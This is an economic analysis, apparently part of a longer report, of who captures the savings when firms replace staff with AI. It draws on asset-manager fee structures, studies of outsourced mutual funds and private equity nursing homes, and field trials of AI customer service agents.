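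Most managers haven't seen a change in returns either way. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February 2026. Its report, *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026), found that 69% had become more efficient but only 8% had measured better returns. Just 5% let AI make investment recommendations or trades with any autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Will Clarify What Asset Managers Are Paid For* (2026), written by a fund manager for the CFA Institute, predicts that AI will first help managers handle more money with the same research, while returns stay much the same. When the fee is a percentage of the money managed, that benefit goes to the manager.

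### How much managers actually save

The $5 million saving in the example is low compared with consultants' estimates. Schopf (2026), in *AI and the Future of Portfolio Manager Compensation*, cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could affect 25% to 40% of asset managers' costs. If the manager of the $10 billion fund spends $35 million of its $50 million fee, savings on that scale would be about $9 million to $14 million a year. Schopf also quotes an investor who picks managers for a wealthy family and doesn't expect active funds to get much cheaper. The investor suspects managers will spend the savings on AI usage and unusual data, because they will need both to keep their edge.

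Most of the saving would come from junior staff. The consultancy BCG estimates that AI could free up 50% to 65% of the work that junior analysts traditionally do, but only 5% to 10% of a portfolio manager's, according to eFinancialCareers. Portfolio managers, who make the final decisions, would mostly stay, so a fund could lose much of its research staff without any change to the managers named in its brochure.

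Surveys disagree about how many managers have cut costs with AI. Webindia123's *Only 8% of fund managers report improved investment returns from AI adoption* (2026) reports that 24% of managers in the Mercer survey said AI had reduced their costs. The accounting firm Grant Thornton (2026) put the figure at 50%. Mercer asked about investment processes, while the managers in Grant Thornton's survey mostly used AI in administration, where savings are probably easier to find. Neither figure comes from audited accounts. The consultancy Strategy& looked for an effect on managers' business results and found that the hoped-for savings had not yet appeared, according to pressetext's *Asset Manager verspielen KI-Kostenvorteile* (November 2026).

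McKinsey's *How AI could reshape the economics of the asset management industry* found that asset managers' costs had stayed roughly flat as a share of assets despite heavier spending on technology, and that firms that spent more on it were not consistently more productive.

What happened to past savings is less clear. According to BCG, the industry's assets more than tripled over the last 15 years and its revenue more than doubled, while profit margins barely changed. If revenue grew more slowly than assets, the average fee rate fell. That would suggest competition eventually passes some savings on to investors, although a shift of money into cheap index funds could also explain the drop.

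### Fee designs compared

Investors and managers have several alternatives to a flat percentage fee. The table applies each to the same $10 billion fund, with AI that saves $5 million a year and lowers returns by 0.10 percentage points. Unless the fund locks its investors in, they leave at the assumed rate.

| Fee design | Who gets the $5m saving | Manager's result from the switch over ten years |
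|---|---|---|
| Percentage fee of 0.50% | Manager | +$42m |
| Breakpoints: 0.50% on the first $5bn, 0.40% above | Manager | +$43m |
| 0.50% plus or minus 10% of the gap to a benchmark | Manager | +$32m |
| Two-and-twenty, investors locked in | Manager | +$30m |
| Two-and-twenty, investors free to leave | Manager | −$2m or worse |
| 0.50%, with research costs charged to the fund | Investors | −$4m |
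| Fee set by a budget that investors approve | Investors | About $0 |

Breakpoints are asset levels above which the fee rate falls. In this fund they cut the yearly bill from $50 million to $45 million, but investors get that discount whether or not the manager uses AI. Breakpoints give investors a share of the savings from growth, and a manager that replaces its analysts saves money without growing. They also slightly weaken the manager's incentive to earn good returns, because it earned only 0.40% on the assets it loses when the fund shrinks.

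A symmetric performance fee rises when the fund beats a benchmark, such as a share index, and falls by the same formula when the fund trails it. US law generally requires this symmetry when a fund open to the general public charges for performance. If the fee changes by 10% of the difference, the manager bears an extra $1 million a year of the investors' $10 million loss. That raises the manager's returned share from 0.08 to about 0.18, which is still too low to change its decision.

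The manager would keep its analysts only if the share were at least about 42%, which is impractical because luck would move the fee too much. A standard deviation of 3 points on $10 billion is $300 million, so with a 42% share the manager's fee would typically swing by about $126 million a year, on a base of $50 million. Even with a 10% share, it would swing by $30 million. Under the square rule in Lindqvist's model, raising the share from 10% to 42% would make the manager's charge for bearing that risk about 18 times as large.

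Hedge funds and private equity funds (which buy whole companies) traditionally charge two-and-twenty, meaning 2% of assets each year and 20% of profits. On $10 billion, the 2% alone is $200 million. When returns fall by 0.10 points, the manager's share of the profits falls by $2 million a year. Private equity investors usually commit their money for about ten years, so few can leave, and the manager still gains $30 million from replacing its analysts. In a hedge fund that investors can leave, the manager also loses the 2% fee on every dollar withdrawn. Over ten years it loses about $52 million in fees and profit share, plus its cut of the profits on the withdrawn money. The hedge fund manager would keep its analysts, but only because its investors pay at least four times as much as those in the ordinary fund.

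A manager charging two-and-twenty takes a fifth of any gains but doesn't pay back a fifth of any losses, so in a bad year its income falls to the 2% fee.

Portfolio managers can also put their own money into the fund. Cohen and colleagues found that those with larger stakes traded less predictably, perhaps because they tried harder. But a personal stake makes little difference to the decision to replace analysts. A manager with $10 million in the fund would lose $10,000 a year if its annual return fell by 0.10 percentage points.

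If the fund pays for research, the saving goes to investors. They still lose $10 million of return but pay $5 million less in costs, so they end up $5 million a year worse off. The manager gets no part of the saving and loses about $4 million in fees over the ten years, so it has no reason to make the switch. The weakness of this design is that the manager may overspend, because investors pay. Suppose the manager buys a $20 million AI system, charges it all to one fund and uses it for five others. That fund's investors pay for the whole system, and the manager gets better results in the other five for free. The manager might also keep analysts it no longer needs.

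### What private fund investors have negotiated

Investors have the most power to negotiate these terms in private funds, which include private equity, because many of these investors are pension funds with billions to invest. They can also ask what the manager spends. The *Fees & Expenses Survey* (2026) by the magazine Private Funds CFO covered 132 US managers of such funds in February and March 2026, mostly through their chief financial officers. Of these managers, 5%, or about seven firms, said that savings from automation had indirectly reduced their management fees.

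Most respondents said that AI had not saved them anything yet, so they had nothing to pass on. The 5% figure therefore does not prove that managers keep the money. To measure pass-through, the survey would have to show how many of the firms with savings had cut their fees.

So far the managers are mostly paying for AI themselves. Colleen Fay of the accounting firm Withum, which sponsored part of the survey, said firms treat it as infrastructure that benefits the whole organisation, so it is hard to justify charging it to a single fund. Theodore Edwards, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, had not seen any manager charge AI costs to a fund, and thought any who did would have to show investors a real benefit. But one finance chief who pays for AI out of the firm's own budget said that might change if the firm began using it extensively to run its funds and find deals.

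If managers charged funds for AI while keeping the savings on staff, investors would be worse off than under either system on its own. In the $10 billion example, suppose the manager spends $3 million a year on AI and saves $8 million on analysts. Moving the AI bill to the fund would raise the manager's net saving from $5 million to $8 million and cost investors another $3 million, even if returns before expenses didn't change.

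Something similar has already happened with other costs. Neal Prunier of the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents investors in private funds, told the magazine that management fees are now often below 2%, but that managers pass on so many expenses that members feel their total cost has gone up. He thought the management fee should cover any AI tool that helps the whole organisation. ILPA's standard reporting form for managers now has a line for internal technology costs, so investors could at least see if those charges began to rise.

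One firm in the survey, LongRange Capital, has gone much further. It sets its management fee each year from a budget that its investors approve, and corrects it after an annual audit. The fee comes to about 1%. Its finance chief, Michele Reing, said the firm makes no money from the gap between its fees and its costs. If LongRange replaced an analyst with AI, the saving would therefore go to its investors, who also see the plan in advance. Their position is close to that of the government that runs its own prison in the model of Hart and colleagues.

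ILPA is now trying to change who pays another cost, the legal and administrative work of setting up a fund. Investors normally pay for this work, but the manager picks the lawyers and sets their budget. John Bradley, who oversees private investments for Florida's state pension board, complained in ILPA's announcement (2026) that investors often pay a fund's lawyers to negotiate against them. As with AI, the manager makes the decision, but here it passes on an expense instead of keeping a saving.

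ILPA's *The Alignment Gap*, the guidance that came with the announcement, recommends that investors pay these costs only up to a cap of 5 basis points of the fund's target size or $10 million, whichever is lower. Investors and the manager would split anything above the cap equally. In ILPA's example of a $10 billion fund that spends $6.5 million, the cap is $5 million, so investors pay $5.75 million and the manager pays $750,000. The lawyers would also have to show investors their rates and a draft budget. ILPA thinks large, established managers should pay the whole cost, but it did not make this a general rule because new managers might then be unable to start a fund.

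The guidance is voluntary and covers only the cost of forming a fund, but investors could ask for the same terms on research. If the manager of the $10 billion fund had to give investors half of its $5 million saving, they would receive $2.5 million a year, or 2.5 basis points. The manager would still replace its analysts and gain about $19 million over ten years. It would prefer to keep them only if it had to give up more than 90% of the saving, because it bears so little of the lost return. ILPA's other idea, that investors should see the budget, may matter more here. The returns would take 3,600 years to show a difference, but an investor who knows that research spending has fallen by $5 million can ask what replaced it.

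### What US law asks of fund boards

Ordinary savers in a mutual fund can't negotiate with the manager the way a pension fund can, so US law gives part of that job to the fund's board of directors. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the board and a majority of its independent directors must approve the manager's contract, usually every year. The directors must request and evaluate the information they reasonably need to judge its terms. Section 36(b), added in 1970, gives the manager a fiduciary duty over its fee, meaning a legal duty to put the investors' interests first, and lets investors sue over excessive fees.

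Courts judge lawsuits over excessive fund management fees by factors from a 1982 decision, Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch. They look at the quality of the service, what the manager earns from the fund, what comparable funds charge and how carefully the independent directors did their work. They also consider whether the fund has economies of scale, meaning that the cost per dollar managed falls as it grows, and whether investors share the savings. Funds must publish the board's reasons for approving the contract, including whether it thinks the fee reflects these economies.

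AI fits awkwardly into this list. When a $10 billion fund replaces its analysts with AI, its costs fall but its size stays the same, so strictly speaking there is no economy of scale for the board to share with investors. Instead, the manager's profit rises, which directors should see if they ask for its costs. But if AI later allows the fund to grow to $20 billion without hiring anyone, that is an economy of scale, and a much larger one than a fund with human analysts would get. A board could prepare by adding fee breakpoints before the fund grows.

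However, directors don't have to pass on any particular share of the saving. In Jones v. Harris Associates (2010), the Supreme Court held that a fee breaks the law only if it is so large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from arm's-length bargaining. It also told courts to give considerable weight to the decision of a well-informed, independent board. Investors have lost almost every such case that reached judgment. A board that asked about the $5 million and left the fee at 0.50% because similar funds charge the same would very probably have met the standard.

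## What studies of outsourced services found

Fund companies outsourced investment decisions long before AI could do any of the work. A company that sells mutual funds often hires a separate firm, called a sub-adviser, to choose the investments in some of them. By 2024 outside firms ran more than 30% of US share funds, managing about $740 billion, according to *The Risk of Outsourcing* by Lee, Patel and Venkatesan. These funds charge about the same expenses as the funds that companies run themselves, and investors typically don't know which kind they own.

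Outsourcing a fund's management resembles replacing analysts with AI at an unchanged price, but the fund company gains in a different way. It usually passes the management fee to the sub-adviser and keeps the marketing and distribution fees, so it gains a fund it can sell without hiring a team to run it. None of the fund studies puts a dollar value on that gain, so they can show how large the quality loss L is, but not whether it exceeds the saving S.

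### Outsourced funds earn less

The best-known estimate, from *Outsourcing Mutual Fund Management* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2013), is that outsourced funds trail in-house ones by about 52 basis points a year. On the $10 billion fund in the earlier example, that would be $52 million a year, which is slightly more than the manager's fee but still too little to make the manager keep its analysts.

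Chen, Kubik and Hong (2011), in an earlier draft of the same paper, explain the method in detail. To identify outsourced funds from 1994 to 2007, they compared the name of the company selling each fund with the names of the firms managing it, and used regulatory filings to exclude firms with a common owner. This gave them about 52,000 yearly observations, about 15,000 of them for outsourced funds. They compared monthly returns before expenses, after removing the part that came from exposure to broad markets, small companies, cheap shares and recent winners. They also allowed for each fund's size, age, fees and trading. A gap of 52 basis points would be hard to distinguish from luck in a single fund, but it is clear across thousands of funds.

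The gap in returns could have causes other than outsourcing. Badly run companies might outsource more, or the best managers might run only their own funds. The draft therefore also compares funds within the same company, and funds a firm runs under its own brand with those it runs for others. The gap remains, at 44 to 54 basis points.

Companies might also outsource particular funds, such as those they expect to do badly. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with an instrumental variable, something that pushes companies towards outsourcing but has no other effect on returns. They used the number of funds a company already offered when it launched a new one, given its total assets. A company with many funds for its size has few managers to spare, so it is more likely to hire an outsider for the next one. With this correction, they estimated a gap about three times as large, roughly 1.5 points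 a year.

The number of funds may have other effects, since a company with many products may also supervise each one less. Lee and colleagues, who use the same instrument, tested a version of this concern by checking whether the instrument predicted funds' use of derivatives, which closer supervision might well affect. They found no link, which is mildly reassuring.

The tripling of the gap is also odd. If companies outsource the funds they would run badly themselves, correcting for that choice should shrink the gap. For the gap to grow, companies must be outsourcing funds they would have run unusually well, or outsourcing must do more damage at overstretched companies, where the instrument measures its effect.

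### What the company would have earned itself

Suppose a Boston fund company knows American shares well but knows little about Polish ones. The American fund it runs in-house beats its benchmark by 0.2 points a year, and the Polish fund it outsources trails its benchmark by 0.3, a gap of 0.5 points. If the company had run the Polish fund itself, the fund would have trailed by 0.8. Outsourcing therefore earned the Polish fund's investors an extra 0.5 points a year, even though their fund did worse than the American one.

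Massa and Schumacher, in *Subcontracting in International Asset Management*, argue that fund companies often gain from outsourcing the management of international funds, even though outsourced funds do worse than in-house ones. Using a model of the decision to outsource, they estimate the companies' net gain at 8 to 17 basis points a month. The published version, *Information Barriers in Global Markets* (2019), lowered the estimate to between 4 and 14 basis points a month, which is still about 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points a year. The gains were larger in more isolated markets, where local knowledge should matter most.

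Two other studies find that the difference disappears after they account for how companies and outside firms come to work together. *Outsourcing vs Integration in the Mutual Fund Industry*, by Debaere and Evans, describes companies as running the funds closest to their own expertise and giving the others to firms that have the skill but lack access to investors. Outsourced funds earn less on average, but not after the correction. In *The Scope of International Mutual Fund Outsourcing*, Cumming, Schwienbacher and Zhan (2015) found that funds based in Europe had higher returns for the risk they took if they used outside investment advice, but this advantage also disappeared after a similar correction.

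Broman, Densmore and Shum Nolan (2019), in *The Geography of Sub-advisors, Managerial Structure, and the Performance of International Equity*, found that hiring a sub-adviser abroad does not give a fund an information advantage. Funds outsourced to another country underperformed by up to 162 basis points a year after adjusting for risk, mostly where a single sub-adviser was in charge.

The studies disagree about what the outsourced funds would have earned in-house, which nobody can observe. Massa and Schumacher's estimate depends on a correct model of how companies choose which funds to outsource, and Chen and colleagues' estimate depends on an instrument that affects returns only through outsourcing. Neither assumption can be checked directly, so although the difference of 52 basis points is well established, researchers still dispute whether outsourcing caused it.

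For AI, much depends on whether the deployer already has staff who do the job well. An investment manager that lays off a capable research team can't argue that it would have done worse without outside help, so the Polish example offers its investors little reassurance. The argument is much stronger for a small company that uses AI to offer support in a language it could never have afforded to hire staff for.

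### Why outside managers might do worse

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to weak contracts. They draw on Holmström, who argued that a company can steer its own employees in many ways, such as choosing their tasks, but must judge an outside firm mostly by its results. A fund company can't decide which of the sub-adviser's people work on its fund or how much time they spend on it. It therefore relies on the blunt measures of closing the fund or hiring another sub-adviser.

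In the 2011 draft, companies closed 3.4% of their outsourced funds a year, against 1.95% of their in-house ones. After a year in which returns were 13.5 percentage points lower, the chance of closure rose by 1.3 points for an outsourced fund and 0.4 points for an in-house one. Despite this harsher penalty, outsourced funds earned less. The draft's explanation is that they would have done even worse without the threat of closure.

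Lee and colleagues think the threat of losing the contract causes some of the harm. A sub-adviser whose fund ends the year behind its benchmark may lose the contract and all its income, while one that finishes far ahead earns little more than one that finishes just ahead. Suppose a fund is 1 point behind in June. With a cautious portfolio, whose results typically vary by 1 point over the rest of the year, it has a 16% chance of catching up. Tripling the risk raises that chance to 37%. Investors bear the extra risk, and earlier research found that funds that raise their risk do worse on average.

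To test this, the researchers used data on US share funds from 1999 to 2024. They measured how much each fund's daily returns strayed from its benchmark in the second half of the year compared with the first. Funds close to their benchmark at mid-year increased their risk the most, and the pattern was about twice as strong in outsourced funds as in those managed in-house.

Bonuses for portfolio managers could have produced the same pattern, since most managers earn more when their fund does well and lose nothing when it does badly. But in outsourced funds, managers with such bonuses changed their risk no more than managers without them. More than half of the sub-advisers ran just one fund, and those that ran more funds gambled less, as one would expect if fear of losing a contract caused the pattern.

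Over this longer period, outsourced funds trailed by about 6.6 basis points a quarter, or 26 a year, half the older estimate. Most of that gap came from the outsourced funds that had raised their risk the most.

The 2011 draft had found that outsourced funds take less risk than in-house ones. Both findings can be true because the draft measured how far a fund strayed from similar funds over a whole year, while Lee and colleagues measured the change from one half of the year to the next. A sub-adviser could stay close to its peers most of the time and still take more risk in the autumn to keep its contract.

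Favouritism is another explanation, and it doesn't require the manager to be unskilled or to gamble. Many sub-advisers also sell their own funds, which they may favour over the funds they run for others. In *Outsourcing in the International Mutual Fund Industry*, Chuprinin, Massa and Schumacher (2015) identified the selling company and the managing firm for funds around the world from 2001 to 2008. Among funds run by the same firm, those it ran for others trailed its own by 0.85 percentage points a year. Differences in skill between firms can't explain this gap, because the comparison was within firms.

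Part of the difference came from shares in newly listed companies, which often rise on the first day of trading. These made up a 44% larger proportion of the firms' own funds than of the funds they ran for others. The firms' own funds were also better at buying shares before they went up. When investors pulled money out of the firms' own funds, the firms traded more with the outsourced funds, which suggests that they used the outsourced funds as a source of ready cash.

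Chuprinin and colleagues also found that the problem was worse when the client had trouble checking the work. Outsourced funds did 2.64 points a year worse if the selling company and the manager shared no official language. They did better when the manager also had more business of its own, probably because research for one kind of fund helps the other. A deployer that uses the same AI for its own employees and its customers would have a similar reason to fix its faults.

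If a manager favours its own funds, outside investors lose less than the 0.85 points. Suppose a firm runs two funds of equal size and moves $4 million of profit from the client's fund to its own. The gap between the funds grows by $8 million, but the client's investors lose only $4 million, which the other fund's investors gain. This is unfair to the client's investors, but unlike the helpdesk's wrong answers and lost hours, it doesn't cause an overall loss.

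### Safeguards and fees

Fund companies have ways to limit these problems. Many put the sub-adviser's name in the name of the fund, so that bad results damage the sub-adviser's reputation. Lee and colleagues found 63% less of the mid-year gambling in funds with joint names. There was also less of it when the sub-adviser was nearby and, in funds that were doing badly, when the company had hired several sub-advisers for the same fund. More than two thirds of the outsourced funds used at least one of these arrangements, which may be one reason outsourcing keeps growing despite the lower returns.

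But *Management sub-advising in the mutual fund industry* (Moreno, Rodríguez and Zambrana, 2018) found that companies consider such safeguards worth the cost only when investors are good at judging a manager's skill. Investors who can't tell good managers from bad ones are therefore likely to get the least protection.

Cumming and colleagues found a similar split in fees among more than 13,000 European funds. Many of these funds also outsource office work, such as keeping investor records or calculating the fund's value. Funds that outsourced this work charged lower entry fees to institutions but not to ordinary savers, and annual management fees were no lower for either group. If outsourcing saved money, some of the savings reached the customers with the most bargaining power, as with the private funds whose large investors can negotiate terms.

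### Private equity in nursing homes

The fund studies can't fully separate the manager's incentives from the manager's skill, because outsourcing changes both. Research on nursing homes bought by private equity firms comes closer to separating them. A private equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money and typically sells it after three to seven years. The people who run the investment usually keep a fifth of the profit. When such a firm buys a nursing home, the building and the basic service stay the same, and no outside contractor takes over the care. But whoever sets the staffing now gains much more from cutting costs and will probably be gone before a bad reputation can hurt them.

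This is a change of owner rather than outsourcing, but an organization that considers replacing its staff with AI faces the same trade-off between a saving it keeps and harm that falls on others.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 128 deals in which private equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes. They linked these homes to the records of 4.2 million patients on short stays covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and counted only each patient's first stay. Their main measure was whether the patient died during the stay or in the 90 days afterwards, as about one in six did.

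The homes admitted healthier patients after a buyout. Fewer had dementia or depression, and they needed less help with everyday tasks. A simple comparison of death rates is therefore misleading, but it still showed a rise of 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%.

To correct for the change in patients, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from different nursing homes. Most people go to a home near where they live, and half of the patients in the study travelled less than 4.8 miles. For each patient, the researchers took the distance to the closest home owned by private equity and subtracted the distance to the closest one that was not. When this difference was 5 miles lower, the patient was 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a private equity home. Patients with high and low differences were nearly identical in age, sex and health, so where they lived worked somewhat like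 a lottery for which type of home they entered.

With this correction, going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. The increase was between 9% and 12% whether the count covered deaths over 15 days or a full year. This increase implies about 22,500 extra deaths over the twelve years studied.

Staffing probably explains some of this. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and use the toilet, worked 3% fewer hours per patient per day. For the sickest patients, private equity homes added registered nurses, the most highly trained staff, and seem to have kept up the quality of care. Deaths rose by about 14% among lower-risk patients and 8% among high-risk ones, apparently because lower-risk patients suffered more from the lack of everyday attention. A deployer that sends only its hard cases to people could make a similar mistake if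 it misjudges which cases are simple.

Customers had little power to demand better care. Governments pay about three quarters of a nursing home's revenue at fixed daily rates that don't depend on the quality of care, and earlier research found that patients hardly respond to published quality ratings. Medicare's bill for a stay rose by about 8% even though the level of care fell. The homes' reported profits stayed the same, but their interest payments more than tripled, and rents and fees to the new owners also rose.

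The owners' gain and the patients' loss can be compared roughly using the study's figures. Nursing staff account for about half of a home's operating costs, and assistants work about 60% of the nursing hours, so a 3% cut in assistants' hours saves less than 1% of costs, or at most about $120 on an average stay of $13,400. The extra billing brings in about another $1,100. Gupta and colleagues value the lost years of life at $22.4 billion, or about $1 million per death, so two more deaths in every hundred stays amount to a loss to patients of about $20,000 per stay.

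On those numbers, the harm is about 16 times the gain, so the change would have been unprofitable if the owners had borne roughly 6% of the harm. The estimate leaves out other savings the owners may have made, but only very large savings would close the gap. Hart and colleagues left cuts like this out of their prison model.

The 11% figure has limits. The distance method accounts for which patients go to which homes, but not fully for which homes private equity firms choose to buy. The researchers compared each home with itself before the sale and found no sign that its death rate was already rising, which reduces this concern. They studied only for-profit homes and short Medicare stays, so the results may not apply to long-term residents. The figure is also an average, and a further analysis suggested that some patients did slightly better under private equity.

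Other studies they cite are less alarming. Huang and Bowblis, who also used distance, found little evidence of lower quality after buyouts of five chains in Ohio, though they did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity owners increased nursing staff where strong competition gave patients other homes to choose from, and reduced it elsewhere.

### How far the results carry over to AI

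The clearest similarity is in price. Outsourced funds charged about as much as in-house ones, European savers got no discount when funds outsourced their office work, and Medicare paid more after buyouts. A company that replaces its helpdesk staff with AI and keeps its prices the same is in much the same position, and its customers may find it just as hard to see what has changed.

The 11% rise in deaths can't be used to estimate how much harm AI would do or how good it is, because the nursing homes cut hours of care without replacing them, while a deployer that lays off staff has AI do the work, sometimes better than before. The rise does suggest that an owner may accept a great deal of harm when little of it costs the owner money, even in a service where lives are at stake.

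AI is also easier to check than a sub-adviser. A fund company can't sit in on its sub-adviser's meetings, but a deployer can store every conversation its AI has with customers, look for wrong answers, and test the old and new versions on the same questions. It has far better evidence about quality than the fund companies had, at least if its AI supplier doesn't switch models without telling it. But Moreno and colleagues found that companies paid for safeguards mainly when customers could judge quality for themselves. A deployer with a low returned share may store every conversation and examine very few.

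Another difference is that AI keeps improving. Chen and colleagues could treat the gap between outsourced and in-house funds as roughly stable over fourteen years, but a measured gap between AI and staff may be out of date within months. At the helpdesk with a million contacts a year, AI saves $5 million a year and causes $8 million of harm in the first year. If better models cut the harm by 40% a year, it falls to $4.8 million in the second year and $2.9 million in the third. Switching now would leave the company and its customers together about $0.7 million worse off over the three years, while waiting a year would leave them $2.3 million better off.

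The deployer has no reason to wait, because at a returned share of 0.2 it gains $3.4 million in the first year. A permanent ban on the switch would also be a mistake, because it would prevent the gains of every later year. A company that has laid off its staff loses the people it would need to compare the AI with, or to bring back if the improvement never came.

Mistakes also spread differently when one AI system replaces many staff. Suppose a helpdesk has 50 staff, each with a 2% chance of misunderstanding the rule on cancellation fees, and 10,000 customers ask about it in a year. On average, 200 customers get a wrong answer, and rarely more than 600 do. If one AI system answers everybody and has the same 2% chance of getting the rule wrong, the average is still 200, but there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that all 10,000 do.

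Studies that compare averages, like those of funds and nursing homes, would find no difference between these two helpdesks. Most sub-advisers also ran a single fund, so one firm's bad judgement affected only one group of investors. But many competing companies may use the same AI model, so customers who leave one over a wrong answer could get the same answer from the next.

Repeated errors have one advantage for customers because they are easier to find and prove. When fifty people each explain a fee slightly differently, the result is many separate disputes, and most customers will drop theirs. If a single system gave 10,000 households the same wrong answer, the company can see from its records who they are and what each was told. The company could correct the answer in an afternoon, and a regulator that proved one case would have most of the evidence it needed to prove the rest.

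## What happened to quality when AI took over customer service

A deployer can measure how AI changes its service by giving the AI to randomly chosen staff and comparing their results with those of the rest. Alibaba did this in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping platform, where about 38,000 remote workers answered customers' questions by chat. Of the 647 workers in the trial, 302 got an AI system that handled standard chats by itself while they watched and could step in. The other 345 answered every chat themselves. The trial ran for 17 days, and the data include 680,676 chats from the trial and the two weeks before it.

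In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, software sorted the chats of workers with and without AI in the same way, and classified only 5.8% as standard enough for the AI. In those chats, customers of the workers with AI gave ratings 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Their chats were also about 15.5% shorter (the paper reports 16.8%, which is a logarithmic difference).

The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Comparing workers hour by hour instead of day by day showed a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. So a few more customers probably had to come back.

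Access to the AI also raised workers' ratings by 0.091 points on the 94% of their chats it wasn't involved in, and made those chats slightly shorter. Workers switched to other customers less often in the middle of a conversation, probably because the AI was handling some of their work. Across all chats, length fell by about 3%, and neither ratings nor repeat contact changed significantly.

That average depends on the AI handling few chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the AI took more than about 18% of chats. But the benefit to the other chats might grow as the AI handled more, so the real threshold could be higher.

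### When a person took over

An escalation is the transfer of a conversation from an AI system to a person. Alibaba's software escalated a chat when the AI couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also choose to take over. The researchers paired 11,069 AI chats with chats that a person had handled throughout, matching them on factors that included the topic, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message.

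| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Escalated because the request was too hard | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Escalated because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |

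The 48% in the first row appears in the paper as 64.6%, again because of the logarithms.

When the request was too hard for the AI, workers who took over could still make the chat go well, though it took some extra time. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats they sent about nine messages after taking over, compared with ten after a technical escalation, and made less effort to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. The researchers suggest this was learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe effort is useless. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier, before the customer's mood had worsened much.

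Pay may have contributed too. For chats that only people handled, Alibaba multiplied the pay per chat by a quality bonus, while pay for standard chats depended on their number. But the same rule covered technical escalations, where ratings held up. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, who worked on the study, suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for people who take over from a failed AI.

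The result for frustrated customers probably overstates the damage. A chat is counted in that row because the customer became annoyed, and some of those customers would have been just as annoyed with a person. Matching on the first message can't correct for this. The chats that the AI finished alone have the opposite bias, because they went smoothly enough that nobody intervened, yet customers still rated them 0.858 points lower.

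Those smooth chats account for roughly two thirds of the fall in ratings, so better escalation would fix only part of the problem. The researchers think the AI's style of communication lowered the ratings, because customers came back no more often than they did after talking to a person.

### When AI helped the staff instead

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested an AI assistant that wrote suggestions for workers and never messaged customers itself. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The experiment covered about 2.56 million chats and 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job. Workers who had the assistant used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats.

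Giving workers the assistant raised their ratings by 0.042 points and shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Repeat contact within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer customers stayed the same. The assistant's suggestions don't give a worker the authority to approve a refund, for example.

The effects varied widely between workers. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.812 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the trial. For the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.283 points and repeat contact rose by 0.9 percentage points. The best workers seem to have used the time they saved to start helping other customers, and then taken longer to reply to the first. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an earlier study of 5,179 support staff, also found that novices gained most. With an AI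 assistant, they solved 34% more problems an hour, compared with 14% more for staff on average.

AI's effects on weak and strong workers at Alibaba may differ less than they appear to. Some workers with the lowest ratings before a trial were merely unlucky, and their ratings would have risen anyway. In the lowest fifth, the ratings of workers with the assistant rose by 0.797 points between the two periods. An effect of 0.812 points would mean that similar workers without AI did not improve, which is hard to believe.

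The two Alibaba experiments tested different ways of using AI, and the one customers liked better saved less. The assistant saved only five seconds a chat and still needs a person in every conversation. A company that wants to employ fewer people has to let the AI talk to customers by itself.

### Newer systems

Alibaba's 2024 system is far behind current models, and deployers can now hand over much more of the work. At T-Tech, an AI agent answers customers' questions about the company's refer-a-friend bonus programme. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compared the agent with the company's older scripted bot in an eight-day randomised trial, with about 17,500 conversations for each.

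The share of conversations closed without a member of staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and staff time per customer fell by 30%. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Expert reviewers found mistakes in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. The company saved money and customers got better answers. The trial had no group served only by people, so it can't show whether staff would have done better.

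Some of the remaining difference between AI and people may come from what each can look up. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in past replies from T-Tech's staff and could fully confirm only about three quarters of them from the records available to the AI. About half of the unconfirmed claims involved customer records that were missing or incomplete. The staff could look up information and take actions that the AI could not.

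*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the bank Nubank's AI agents with its expert staff, using a score based on how likely customers are, straight after a contact, to recommend the service. The agent for managing cards came within 1.1 points of the staff. The agents that explain products, discuss credit limits and trace missing cards scored 6 to 10 points lower than the staff, and the one for overdue debts scored 23.6 points lower.

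These gaps may understate the staff's advantage. When an AI agent can't solve a problem, it passes the customer to a person, so some customers had already had a bad experience before they reached staff. But the agents are improving quickly. The agent that traces missing cards gained 37 points over its first version, which could only search help pages and transfer the customer. Later versions could track the delivery and send a new card. A version built on GPT-5 also did better with customers than one built on GPT-4.1.

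AI has already outdone people at interviewing job applicants, which resembles customer service. In a field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. The AI asked its questions more consistently than human interviewers did and gathered more useful information. Consistency is also a problem for a helpdesk with fifty people, whose answers vary.

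### What each measure picks up

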